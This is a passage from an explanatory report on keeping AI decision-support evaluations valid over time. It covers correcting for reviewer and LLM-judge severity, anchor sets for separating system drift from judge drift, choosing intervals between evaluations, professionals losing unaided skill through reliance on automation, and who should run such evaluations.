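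Reviewer A scored alone until 21 May, when reviewer B joined. In the batches they shared, B's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's (the standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average). If B takes over half of A's cases, the average score falls by about 0.40 standard deviations (0.5 × 0.79), even if the system has not changed.

Something very close to this happened at micro1. Between 9 May and 10 August, the raw average rose by 0.13 standard deviations. Zhang and Esposito estimate that the system improved by 0.48 and that B's arrival hid 0.34 of that (the figures don't add up exactly because of rounding). Over the whole study, the corrected trend was 0.102 standard deviations a month, but the raw trend was flat at 0.002, so anyone relying on the raw averages would have concluded that five months of engineering had not improved the system.

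An evaluator should estimate each reviewer's severity separately for each criterion. B was 1.40 standard deviations stricter than A about delays but only 0.13 stricter about conversation structure. B was more lenient than A about critical failures, such as sound and picture being badly out of sync, reporting them in 2.0% of interviews, compared with A's 5.0%. The two differed most on criteria that require a judgement of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and hardly at all on whether the video froze. Physicians would probably differ in the same way, more over whether advice was cautious enough than over whether it stated a dose.

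### Correcting for severity

The correction is possible because A and B scored the same system in the same fortnight. An invented example shows how it works when reviewers come and go over several years. The reviewers active in a given year each score an equal share of that year's cases.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's average | 70 | 74 | – |
| B's average | – | 62 | 65 |
| C's average | – | – | 79 |
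| Raw average | 70 | 68 | 72 |
| Average on A's scale | 70 | 74 | 77 |

In year 2, A and B score the same system, so their 12-point difference means that B is stricter. Adding 12 to B's average in year 3 gives 77 on A's scale, even though A has left. C's average that year is 79, so C is 2 points more lenient than A would have been. The raw averages dip and then recover slightly, although the system improved every year. If B had left with A and C had scored year 3 alone, nobody could have told whether 79 meant a better system or a more lenient judge.

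The method assumes that reviewers receive cases without regard to difficulty. Otherwise, B may look strict only because B gets the harder ones. Having both reviewers score the same sample of cases avoids this problem. The method also assumes that severity stays constant over time and shifts every score by about the same amount. Zhang and Esposito checked this by calculating the gap between A and B in each of the nine batches A and B shared. B was stricter every time, but the gap ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations, which is more variation than chance would easily explain (*p* = 0.015). The method is therefore good enough for measuring a trend over several months, but not for judging a single batch.

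As a further check, they used A's scores alone, which need no correction for B, and found a similar improvement of 0.124 standard deviations a month. Neither check would reveal a change that A and B shared, so if both became more lenient over the summer, the system would seem to improve. A change in the cases could also make it seem to improve, and the share of interviews for software jobs rose from 17% in March to 27% in May.

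For pass-or-fail verdicts, subtracting a fixed number of percentage points works badly, because the effect of a strict judge depends on how good the outputs are. The many-facet Rasch model, which *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) outlines, deals with this by working in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of a pass divided by the chance of a fail. With judges included, it can take this form:

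log-odds of a pass = quality of the system − difficulty of the case − severity of the judge

If a new judge is stricter by 1 on this scale, a pass rate of 90% on a given kind of case falls to 77%, and a pass rate of 50% falls to 27%. The same judge therefore lowers a good system's pass rate by 13 points and a mediocre system's by 23.

### Telling drift in the system from drift in its judges

To detect a change that all the judges share, the evaluator needs an anchor set, which is a fixed, secret set of cases with well-established answers. The hospital should keep the cases, the system's outputs from the first evaluation, and the scores those outputs received. In every later round, the hospital runs the current system on the same cases, and the current judges score both the old and new outputs without knowing which are which.

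If all the scores were 82 at the first evaluation and the latest score on new cases is 76, the anchor set can separate the main explanations:

| Old outputs, scored again | Current system on the anchor cases | Current system on new cases | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 | 82 | 76 | The cases have become harder |
| 82 | 76 | 76 | The system has got worse |
| 76 | 76 | 76 | The judges have become stricter |
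| 79 | 76 | 76 | Half of the fall comes from the judges and half from the system |

Machine judges need this check as much as people do. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models score Brazilian school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The strictest and most lenient models were 219 points apart, although all 12 matched the human ranking of the essays about equally well (correlations of 0.47 to 0.56). Severity shifted in all five comparisons between an older model and its successor, by as much as 133 points. Recalibrating the newer model on essays with human scores reduced the 133-point false change to 0.1, though the models still disagreed about individual essays. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, point out that such corrections add negligible computing compared with a single round of machine judging.

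The number of anchors a service needs depends mostly on the size of the shift it wants to catch. For the usual 80% chance of detection, it needs about 7.85 × (*s*/*d*)² anchors, where *d* is the shift and *s* is the standard deviation of the changes in individual scores when judges rescore the same outputs. If *s* is 10 points, catching a 5-point shift takes about 31 anchors and a 2-point shift about 196. Similarly, Sunkavalli could catch four of the five shifts with 20 essays but needed about 100 to catch the smallest.

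*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) presents a version of the method for services that monitor their scores continuously. One alarm tracks the system's scores, and another tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores on the anchors. If only the score alarm goes off, the verdict is that the system has changed. If the anchor alarm goes off first, or within a set number of cases after the score alarm, the verdict is that the judge has changed. The system may have changed too, but nobody can tell until the judge is recalibrated.

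Too few anchors can lead to the wrong verdict, which can be worse than a missed warning. A hospital might withdraw a good update because the judge had become harsher. In one of Li's simulations, the judge suddenly scored everything 0.25 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors, and one rescored after every five cases, the drop was never blamed on the system in 60 runs. With 50 anchors, and one rescored after every 20 cases, it was blamed on the system in 48 of 60, because the lower scores set off the system's alarm long before the anchors had provided enough evidence that the judge had changed.

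Frequent checking also produces false alarms. Li found that repeating an ordinary 5% significance test after each new anchor score gave a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed. Even 12 independent monthly tests at the same 5% level have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. A service that checks often needs a stricter significance threshold for each check or a method designed for repeated testing, such as the one Li used.

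### How anchor sets leak and age

An anchor set is useful only while it stays secret. A supplier who obtains the cases can tune the software to them, and a hospital that sends them to an online model no longer controls where they go. Human judges may remember a case and repeat their old verdict, which would hide a change in their standards.

To detect a leak, evaluators can split the original cases at random, use half as the regular anchors and keep the other half sealed. If the system later scores 90 on the regular anchors and 80 on a large enough sample of the sealed cases, someone has probably tuned it to the regular anchors. Evaluators can use each sealed case only once or twice before it is no more secret than the others.

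The answers can also go out of date. If a new guideline replaces the recommended drug, judges who follow it will seem to have drifted, and a system that recommends the new drug will lose points for a correct answer. Li proposes relabeling the anchors periodically against the current standard. Cases can become outdated too. A set from 2016 may contain no images from the scanners a hospital uses now.

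Replacing the anchors gradually, perhaps a quarter in each round, is better than replacing them all at once. If the judges score the outgoing and incoming cases in the same round, the hospital can measure how much harder the new ones are, much as reviewer B's overlap with A and C connected their scores in the earlier example.

### How long to wait between rounds

Even a perfectly comparable score describes the system only at the time of the evaluation. Zhang and Esposito assume that the system's true state changes unpredictably after that, so that uncertainty about it, measured as variance (the square of the standard deviation), grows by the same amount, *q*, each week. If evaluations are *h* weeks apart, the added variance averages *qh*/2 over the interval.

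Let *c* be the cost of a round and *κ* the cost of acting on an outdated estimate, per week and per unit of variance. The average weekly cost is then

*c*/*h* + *κqh*/2

The first term falls as the interval gets longer and the second rises. Their sum is lowest where the two are equal, which gives the rule

*h* = √(2*c*/(*κq*))

If a round costs $2,000 and *κq* is $40, then *h* = √(4,000/40) = 10 weeks. A *κq* of $40 means that the weekly cost of relying on the old evaluation rises by $40 each week without a new one.

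| Weeks between rounds | Evaluation cost per week | Cost per week of outdated estimates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $400 | $100 | $500 |
| 10 | $200 | $200 | $400 |
| 20 | $100 | $400 | $500 |
| 40 | $50 | $800 | $850 |

Waiting twice or half as long as the ideal adds only 25% to the total, so the rule can be useful even though *κ* and *q* are hard to estimate. If the true value of *κq* were four times the hospital's guess, the hospital's interval would be only twice as long as it should be.

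The cost of a round is the easiest number to find. Reviewers' pay at micro1 averaged $7,806 a month, or roughly $3,600 a fortnight, and specialist physicians would cost more. *κ* depends on how much harm a worse system does and how many people it affects. All else being equal, a system that advises on 100 times as many patients has a *κ* 100 times as large, so it should be evaluated ten times as often.

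The rule ignores sampling error, and accounting for it would make the best interval somewhat shorter. The rule suits measures that become available within weeks or months, so an endoscopy unit can't use it to decide how often to count later cancers. It also assumes that someone will act on the results. Zhang and Esposito prove that, in their model, evaluation has no value at any frequency if nobody can change the system in response.

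Zhang and Esposito didn't know *κ* for micro1, so they couldn't calculate its best interval. Instead they calculated when uncertainty would grow as large as *D*, the biggest change they had seen around an update (0.20 standard deviations). This takes (*D*² − *P*)/*q* weeks, where *P* is the variance remaining just after a round. They estimated the movement that the firm's records didn't explain at 0.086 standard deviations in a week, which makes *q* about 0.0074, and their forecasts imply a *P* of about 0.003. That gives (0.04 − 0.003)/0.0074, or about five weeks, after which the firm could no longer tell whether a change as large as *D* had happened.

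The estimate is very imprecise because it rests on only 14 batches, and the plausible range runs from 1 to 21 weeks. Nearly all the unexplained movement also came from one jump in late May, rather than the steady drift the model assumes. Once Zhang and Esposito allowed for that jump, they estimated the remaining drift at zero. Five weeks is therefore not a reliable figure for how long an evaluation normally stays valid. AAPHelp, for comparison, lost 23 percentage points of accuracy over 15 years, or about 1.5 points a year if the fall was steady. A hospital with no estimate of its own could start with short intervals between evaluations and lengthen them if scores change little over several rounds.

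### Version logs and early rounds

The largest jump in the study, 0.34 standard deviations, came in late May, seven weeks after the last logged update. Someone may have changed a setting that the log didn't cover. The company supplying the underlying model may have altered it without renaming it. The applicants may also have been different. Zhang and Esposito couldn't tell which explanation was right, although a fuller log might have let them rule some out.

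A useful log covers the judges and the cases as well as the software, and the hospital can use it to decide when to bring the next evaluation forward.

| What to log, with dates | Reason for an early round | First step |
|---|---|---|
| Software version, underlying model, thresholds and settings | An update that could alter the advice | Run the old and new versions on the anchor cases |
| Judges, their share of the cases, machine-judge version and scoring guide | A new judge, judge version or guide | Have the old and new judges score the same outputs |
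| Users, referral routes and types of case | A new clinic, or a large change in who is referred | Compare results within each type of case |
| Guidelines and definitions of outcomes | A change that makes some old answers wrong | Relabel the affected anchors |

A serious incident or a sudden rise in complaints should also bring the next round forward, even if the log shows no change.

The early round should report serious failures separately from the overall score. Around micro1's update of 12 April, the overall score rose by 0.20 standard deviations while the rate of critical failures rose by 4.7 percentage points. The cause is uncertain because there were only two batches on each side of the update. The recording software also had a fault that could overwrite the first part of an interview when an applicant reconnected, so some of these failures may have been in the recording rather than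 the interview. The log should therefore include changes to whatever records the cases.

### Checking against complaints

Complaints are a useful check on the scoring guide because they come from people who have never seen it. At micro1, support tickets about interviews rose by 3.7% a month from May to September, though this could be due to chance. Interviews grew faster, so tickets per interview fell by about 7% a month. Relative to tickets about general technical problems, interview tickets fell by about 10% a month. These declines agree with the improvement in the corrected scores, which the raw averages did not show.

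Comparing complaints with technical tickets matters because a new complaints form or a busier website would probably affect both. Even so, complaints can support only a conclusion about the direction of change. Many people who experience a failure never report it, and micro1's applicants changed over the summer in ways that might have made them more or less likely to complain.

In another episode at micro1, the average overall impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10 on a test version of the system, while the scores on the nine criteria barely moved. The reviewers evidently saw a problem that none of the criteria covered. A scoring form should include at least one general question, and someone should read the comments when the answers to it diverge from the detailed scores.

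A welfare office, for example, could use successful appeals as an outside signal. It could count them per 1,000 decisions and compare that rate with the rate in a type of case where caseworkers don't use the system. If the system's score is rising but the rate of successful appeals is rising faster than in the comparison cases, the office should check the scoring guide and the judges before it reports an improvement.

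## Keeping people who can do the work without the system

Labelling samples, rescoring anchor cases and correcting a machine judge all require people who can tell on their own whether an answer is right. A service can run short of these people without noticing, because its everyday results come from staff and software working together.

### How a service loses the skill

Suppose 20 radiologists in a screening unit each find 85% of cancers unaided and 90% with detection software. Every year a tenth of the staff leave, and their replacements, who trained with the software, find 90% of cancers with it but 70% without it. After ten years, about seven of the original 20 are left. The unit still finds 90% of cancers with the software, but without it the radiologists now find about 75% on average, even though none of them has lost any skill.

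The remaining seven may also get worse as they practise less. The unit won't notice either change unless it tests people without the software, and it has no earlier unaided scores for the newcomers to compare with.

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, describes a similar gap in the data AI companies publish about how people use their assistants. Measuring a change in skill requires comparing what someone can do unaided before and after a period of use. Usage data cover the tasks people bring and the output they get, but they don't include either measure of unaided skill. A hospital's log of accepted and rejected recommendations also lacks both measures.

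### The accounting firm that withdrew its software

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a firm that discovered its loss of skill only after removing its software. The firm, which the paper calls AccComp, is an accounting company in northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. The software was used to track clients' fixed assets, such as machinery, buildings and cars. Accountants spread the cost of each asset over several years (depreciation), and in AccComp's country the rules for company accounts differ from those for tax. Someone has to record the difference, or the mismatch grows from year to year and becomes hard to trace.

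AccComp's accountants did much of this by hand until 2008, when the firm bought a program that the researchers call FAMSyst. They entered each asset's price and depreciation method, and the program calculated the rest and produced a report laid out like the tax office's form. FAMSyst did more of the work than a system that only gives advice, but the accountants were still legally responsible for the reports.

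The firm took some precautions. FAMSyst could explain its calculations, and its supplier offered training. One accountant, the "key user", attended outside courses and taught the others what had changed. But the firm only encouraged the others to attend those courses, and nobody tested their skills. The program rarely made mistakes, so the accountants seldom opened its explanations. One of them, Amy (a pseudonym, like the other names), recalled losing interest during internal training. When the tax office sent a query, her colleague Mary pasted in the answer FAMSyst suggested.

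In 2015 AccComp's managers replaced FAMSyst and the main accounting system with a single product, to make the firm's IT more uniform. The new product had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants went back to spreadsheets. The key user disliked the decision and soon left. Some months later, the tax office and clients began asking about mismatches in the balance sheets. Nobody had recorded the depreciation differences, and Amy said the accountants hadn't known that FAMSyst used to record them. AccComp had to call in consultants from FAMSyst's supplier to correct the figures.

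The accountants asked for automatic functions in the new system, but the managers thought the staff should have the knowledge themselves. The accountants worked out FAMSyst's method from old client files and spreadsheets, studied the tax rules and wrote manuals. The firm ran workshops on example cases and made training compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after FAMSyst's withdrawal, the accountants' skills were clearly improving.

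Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss of skill as a feedback loop. Relying on the program makes a tedious task easier, and when nothing goes wrong, people stop paying attention to how the task works. Their skill fades, so they find it harder to do the task by hand or give up the program. A similar loop affects managers, who see good results and no reason to enforce training. A supplier also gains bargaining power over a customer that can't work without its product.

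The case involves both lost skill and skill that never fully developed. Sue had been at the firm for 15 years and had a good knowledge of the task before she came to depend on the program. Amy and Mary joined the department around the time the program arrived and never learned the finer points of the task.

The evidence is detailed but narrow. The researchers came across the problem by chance in 2016, while interviewing staff about automation generally. They held 25 interviews with 16 people, only four of whom had lost skill themselves. The account relies on memory because nobody had tested the accountants before or after, so it can't show how quickly the skill faded or how often this happens elsewhere. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, says the accountants had used the system for more than a decade, but the dates in the 2023 study indicate seven years.

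According to Rinta-Kahila (2024), the firm's accounting manager still considers the software highly beneficial and thinks the problem was his team's complacency. He may be right about the benefit, since seven years of saved work could be worth more than the trouble that followed. A small yearly test, in which each accountant prepared one client's report by hand and compared it with FAMSyst's, would have given a much earlier warning.

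Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest warning signs that are easier to check than skill. A manager can ask whether staff understand what the system is doing, keep up with changes in the rules, and examine its output before sending it on. When an AccComp director asked an accountant where some numbers in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the FAMSyst report. Such answers are a good reason to test people, though someone who gives a better answer may still be unable to do the work.

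### Whether newcomers learn

Sue had knowledge to recover, but someone who has always worked with the system may have none. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied the learning stage in a randomised experiment from the AI company Anthropic. They recruited 52 people who could program in Python, most with at least seven years' coding experience, and gave them two tasks using Trio, a software library for running several operations at once.

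All participants had written instructions and up to 35 minutes. Half also had an AI assistant that could write complete, correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors. The group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67% (*p* = 0.010). A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the published effect size, is 4 to 30 percentage points. The assistant didn't save a statistically significant amount of time.

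According to Anthropic's own summary, the gap was widest on questions about finding errors. This matters for evaluation because a judge's main job is to notice when an output is wrong.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the assistant's users into six patterns. People who handed over the whole task finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Those who had the assistant write the code, then asked questions until they understood it, took 24 minutes and scored 86%. But the six groups together had only 26 people, who chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so the more curious or capable participants may simply have asked more questions.

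The experiment is evidence about learning a skill rather than losing one, because nobody had mastered Trio beforehand and participants took the quiz right after a single session, in which they had been told to work as fast as possible. The experiment therefore supports the worry about Amy and Mary more than the worry about Sue.

Other trials show that AI assistance can also help people learn. Fan summarises several:

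| Trial | What participants had | Result without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, about 1,000 school pupils | A maths chatbot that gave answers | Exam scores 17% lower than with no AI |
| The same trial | A version that gave hints | No detectable difference from no AI |
| Barcaui, 120 participants | Unrestricted use of a chatbot | 11 percentage points lower after 45 days |
| Contractor and Reyes, 211 participants | An AI assistant | 0.27 standard deviations higher, with most of the gain left after a week |

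In the last trial, people who asked the assistant to explain concepts made most of the gains. Those who used it to write text lost their gains once they no longer had it. Fan thinks the result depends on whether the person or the assistant does the thinking, but points out that no trial has assigned this directly. Researchers can assign a type of assistant, but they can't make people use it in a particular way.

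A similar split appears outside experiments. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site that doesn't enforce limits on AI use, from 2018 to 2025. For most users, a practice style that suggested heavy reliance on AI was associated with slower improvement, but this was not true of those who had qualified for major contests. The study suggests that qualifying had filtered out people who used AI instead of practising. It is observational, so the users may have differed in other ways, but it supports the idea of making newcomers pass a test without AI before giving them access to it.

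### What aviation does

Airlines have faced this problem for longer than hospitals, because autopilots do most of the flying but pilots must take over if the autopilot fails. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert that encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. A US rule that took full effect in 2019 requires airlines to train pilots in simulators on tasks such as flying an instrument approach by hand and coping with unreliable airspeed readings. Airline pilots must also pass regular simulator checks to keep flying passengers.

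If some skills last without practice, practising everything equally would waste time. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) examined how long-term use of automation had affected pilots' manual flying. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's account, 16 pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with three levels of automation. At the lowest level, they had neither the autopilot nor the flight director, a display that shows a pilot how to steer. The researchers measured the share of tasks in which a pilot strayed significantly from the correct speed, altitude or course.

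Werfelman (2015), in *Use It or Lose It*, reports that the pilots had lost proficiency in some of the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, but that other skills were still fairly intact. Hand-eye skills seem to last well once learned thoroughly, while remembering procedures and working out what to do next need regular practice. The study had only 16 pilots, so it is a better guide to which kinds of skill fade than to how much they fade.

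If the same is true in medicine, an endoscopist might still handle the instrument smoothly after years with detection software but be slower to notice a flat growth. Watching the procedure wouldn't reveal the loss. Reading a mammogram depends almost entirely on perception and judgement, so radiologists may be more at risk than pilots, though no one has compared the two directly.

Airlines use simulators to test pilots on rare failures without endangering passengers. A hospital can test its staff on rare cases more cheaply by using archived images. The larger difference is that a pilot who fails a check has to retrain before flying passengers again, whereas AccComp's accountants could skip training without any consequence.

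### The options and their costs

A service can maintain unaided skill across its whole staff or in a small group.

| Option | What the service does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved cases | Everyone handles a random share of cases unaided | Errors the system would have prevented |
| Rotation | Staff take turns working where the system isn't in use | Disrupted schedules, and a site or team without the system |
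| Standing panel | A few people regularly work and take tests unaided | Paid time for practice and testing |
| Training before access | Newcomers pass an unaided test before they get the system | Slower work from trainees |
| Shared panel | Several institutions pay for one panel | Agreements on data, and judges who know less about local cases |

Reserving cases for people to read without the software leads to more missed cancers if their unaided skill has declined. Suppose the screening unit reads 20,000 mammograms a year, 1% of which show cancer, and reserves a tenth of them. Those 2,000 mammograms include 20 cancers. If sensitivity is 85% unaided and 90% with the software, the unit misses one extra cancer a year by reserving cases. If it waits ten years to start and unaided sensitivity has dropped to 75% by then, it misses three extra cancers a year.

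The radiologists also get little practice from the reserved images, since each of the 20 reads 100 a year and sees about one cancer among them. Archived cases with known answers would teach them more, because they would see many more cancers and find out at once which ones they had missed. Alternatively, they could give a verdict on every patient's image before seeing the software's marks, as panel judges should. This would avoid the extra missed cancers, but it carries the same risk that they try less hard on the first reading.

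Rotation gives people longer spells without the system. That may be important, because the Polish endoscopists found fewer adenomas on days without the software even though they regularly worked such days. If the software caused that fall, scattered unaided days weren't enough to prevent it. The same problem could affect a standing panel whose members use the system for the rest of the week. A panel judging the system would be safer if some members didn't use it at all and a colleague who does use it checked their patients' images afterwards.

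Training newcomers before they get access to the system reduces the unit's output at first. If a newcomer works at half the normal speed for six months, the unit loses three months of work. Two newcomers a year would take up the equivalent of half a full-time post. The trials of learning suggest that software could help during training by giving hints or commenting on an answer the trainee has already written. The trainee should take the final test without it.

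Hospitals could share a panel to reduce the staff time each has to provide. If five members each spend one day a week on unaided practice, testing and judging, together they take up one full-time post. Six hospitals could share that for a sixth of a post each. The panel would need enough cases from every hospital, since the Copenhagen trial of AAPHelp showed how much patients and their descriptions of pain can differ between places.

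A cheaper option is to have the system prompt people to think before they accept its advice. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) explains that such prompts have reduced over-reliance in experiments, but mostly within single sessions. People may learn to click through the prompts, or become unable to reflect without them. The prompts also take time that a busy service may not have. Thirty seconds per mammogram would add 167 hours a year in the screening unit.

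### Whether unaided practice preserves skill

None of the trials described so far tested whether professionals who regularly work without a system keep their skill better than colleagues who always use it. Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the Polish colonoscopy study, told Lenharo in June 2026 that there was "no established solution against deskilling". The case for regular practice without the system is based on memory research and aviation's experience. It is reasonable, but a hospital can't use it to determine whether one day a week is too little, enough or more than it needs.

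A trial could randomly assign radiologists to read either a fifth of their cases or none of them without AI for two years, and test everyone on archived images before and after. If changes in radiologists' sensitivity had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, detecting a 5-point difference between the groups would require about 63 radiologists per group. Few hospitals have that many, so several would have to run the trial together. Until then, a service that pays for unaided practice should test whether the practice is working.

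### The size of a yearly test

The test should be able to detect the fall from 85% to 75% in the screening unit. Under the same statistical conventions as for a hold-out group, the number of true cases is

*n* = [1.96√(0.85 × 0.15) + 0.84√(0.75 × 0.25)]² / (0.85 − 0.75)² ≈ 113

This treats 85% as a fixed standard that people have to meet. Comparing this year's score with last year's takes nearly 250 true cases in each year, because last year's score is also an estimate.

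If 1% of patients have cancer, finding 113 cases would take about 11,300 ordinary mammograms, or 377 hours of reading at two minutes each. The unit therefore has to include known cases in the test. It also needs about 316 mammograms from healthy patients to detect a fall in specificity from 90% to 85%. The full set of 429 images takes just over 14 hours to read. About a quarter of them show cancer, and readers who notice this may look harder or mark more images as suspicious than usual. The scores are therefore more useful for comparison with earlier tests of the same kind than as estimates of everyday performance.

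One reader can read all 113 cases, or several readers can share them. Sharing causes little difficulty if the unit only wants to know the average performance of those particular readers. Five panel members could read about 23 true cases each, but their combined score wouldn't show whose performance had fallen. To detect a 10-point fall in each member, the unit has to give every member all 113 cases.

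A national programme with hundreds of readers has a different problem, because it tests some of them to learn about the rest. One reader's answers tend to be alike, just as results from one clinic do in a hold-out study. With the same correction for this clustering, the required number becomes

113 × [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

where *m* is the number of true cases each reader sees and *ρ* measures how alike one reader's results are. If *ρ* is 0.05, which means that readers' true sensitivities vary around 85% with a standard deviation of about 8 points, the programme needs:

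| Readers tested | True cases per reader | Total readings of true cases |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 160 |
| 10 | 25 | 250 |
| 8 | 46 | 368 |
| 6 | 307 | 1,842 |
| 5 | No number is enough | – |

Adding readers helps far more than adding cases. With only five readers, the programme can't rule out having picked weak ones by chance, however many images they read. The table's figures apply when each reader gets different images. If they all read the same ones, an unusually hard set would lower everyone's score, so the programme would need a larger set.

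### The size of a standing panel

AccComp effectively had a one-person panel, and it lost most of its remaining expertise when the key user resigned. If 15% of experts leave each year, a given expert has a 39% chance of leaving within three years. The figures in the next table hold if nobody replaces those who leave, each member judges 80% of cases correctly, and members' mistakes are unrelated.

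| Members | Majority verdict is right | At least three members left after three years | Hours for the yearly test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 23% | 43 |
| 5 | 94% | 71% | 72 |
| 7 | 97% | 92% | 100 |

A panel of five gives only slightly better verdicts than a panel of three. The stronger reason for having five is that the panel can keep working after a few members leave. Replacing members promptly is better still, but if the service waits until the last able member retires, nobody will be left to train a replacement or confirm that they have learned the task. One or two places should therefore go to younger staff who have passed the unaided test.

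A panel of five seems a sensible starting point for a single hospital. A panel covering several specialties needs enough people in each, since a skin specialist can't help judge a mammogram. Sharing panel members between institutions makes most sense for small specialties.

### Which skills to let go

Effort spent preserving a skill is wasted if nobody needs the skill any more. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) reports this argument from Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at MetroHealth in Ohio. He used to worry that younger surgeons who trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open a patient's abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, the technology can deal with many of those complications, and surgeons no longer need to open the abdomen.

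The objection is a good one. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues agree that losing an obsolete skill does no harm, and that maintaining it takes time away from learning something more useful. Few people would pay accountants to practise long division, for example. Chehade said that people have to work towards a solution, not that the problem solved itself.

Failures in his example show up sooner than they do with many decision-support systems. If a surgeon can't deal with a complication, that is usually obvious from the patient's condition within hours or days, so a hospital can give up open surgery gradually and see whether patients come to harm. But a missed cancer may take years to show, and a wrongly refused loan leaves no repayment record. In such cases, the service may need people with the old skill even to find out whether it is obsolete.

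Only some staff need to keep the ability to work without the system, and how many depends on what the service needs them for. If a keyhole operation goes wrong in a way the equipment can't handle, someone has to start open surgery within minutes, so the hospital needs a surgeon who can do that on every shift. If mammography software breaks down, most images can wait a few days. The screening unit could let many of its radiologists depend on the software and still evaluate it properly with five who don't, provided it has another plan for a long breakdown.

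Speaking to the same audience as Chehade, Eric Poon of Duke Health asked which skills clinicians need to retain. Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* quotes one answer from the information scientist Kevin Crowston, who would make some skills "non-negotiable", including checking a calculation, writing clearly and analysing information. Those are sensible minimums for anyone who has to account for a decision, but they are too general for choosing a panel, because a person can excel at all of them and still miss a tumour.

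A service can decide task by task which skills to keep. It can probably let a skill lapse if the outcome appears quickly, someone can check it without the system, and nobody would have to take over in an emergency. For example, a hospital can accept endoscopists getting worse at telling harmless polyps from dangerous ones as long as a pathologist examines the tissue. That check doesn't cover polyps the endoscopist missed, because the pathologist never sees them. The check may also depend on a skill of its own. If the pathologist comes to rely on software too, the hospital has to keep somebody who can read the slides without it.

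## Who should run the evaluation and what powers they need

A hospital with a tested panel, a hold-out group and a set of anchor cases may still learn very little from them if the people in charge of the evaluation can't see the records, want a particular answer or have no say in what happens next. The table compares the usual positions of six candidates for the job, though individual cases vary a lot.

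| Candidate | Access to data | Competence | Interest in the result | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Every version and setting of the software, but outcomes only if customers share them | Strong on the software, weaker on local practice | Sells the system | Can repair or withdraw it |
| Organisation using the system | Cases, decisions and outcomes, but often not the model itself | Knows the work, may lack statisticians | Wants good results, but its managers chose and paid for the system | Can change the threshold, hide the output or switch the system off |
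| Regulator | Whatever it can demand by law | Sees many systems, has little time for each | Has no sales to protect, but may have approved the system | Can restrict or ban it, usually slowly |
| Paid auditor | Whatever the contract provides | Strong on methods, may not know the field | Wants the client's next contract | Can only report |
| Professional registry | Outcomes from many sites, but often no record of the system's advice | Strong in its own field | Members may depend on the system or feel threatened by it | Can publish comparisons |
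| Representatives of the people affected | What others disclose, plus experiences that the records leave out | Know what errors cost, need technical help | Suffer from the errors | Usually none, unless they have votes on a board |

The developer shouldn't run the evaluation alone. In the 2006 review of tools for abdominal pain, developers reported much better results for their own tools than independent evaluators did. The developer still has to take part, because nobody else can explain what changed between versions.

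The organisation using the system is the only candidate that can both collect the outcomes and switch the system off, but it isn't neutral either. In *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, warned that people who use a model are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them, and tend to look only at the parts that affect their own performance figures or pay. For example, a loan officer who gets a bonus for lending more has little reason to report that the model approves too many people.

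A registry can make up for some of this, as the American mammography registries did by recording which radiologists used computer-aided detection. Most registries would have to add a field recording the use of a newer system before they could do the same.

### Access against independence

The people who know most about a system's performance usually also have the most to gain from a good result. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines this conflict in automated driving, where much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. It is a position paper with no new data, but the public records it discusses are a good test of what evaluators can learn from an operator's logs.

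California required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report their mileage and their disengagements, when automated driving stops and a person takes over. The reports are useful for following what one company did, but they can't show whose cars are safest, because each company chose its own vehicles, routes and conditions. A company could presumably have lowered its disengagement rate by testing on easier roads. The reports also left out some development work, such as simulation and driving on private roads or outside California.

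Federal crash reports have other gaps. Companies differ in how much they find out about a crash, and several reports may describe the same one. The reports also don't adjust for miles driven, so a company with more cars on the road tends to report more crashes even if its cars are safer. Waymo got around this by using its own mileage records. Its researchers compared crashes over 7.14 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers. Outsiders couldn't have made this comparison from the public crash reports alone, but Waymo was assessing its own product.

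A hospital's logs have the same weaknesses. Suppose two hospitals use the same system and count the serious incidents staff report in cases where it gave advice. Hospital A sees only emergency patients, and hospital B sees 20,000 emergency patients and 80,000 routine ones.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 12 | 30 |
| Patients | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Incidents per 10,000 patients | 6 | 3 |
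| Incidents per 10,000 emergency patients | 6 | 7 |
| The same, if A's staff report only half of their incidents and B's report all | 12 | 7 |

Hospital A looks better on the count, worse on the rate, better when only emergency patients are compared, and worse if its staff under-report. The logs could be accurate in every case. We couldn't tell even from the last row whether either hospital's patients would have been better off without the system.

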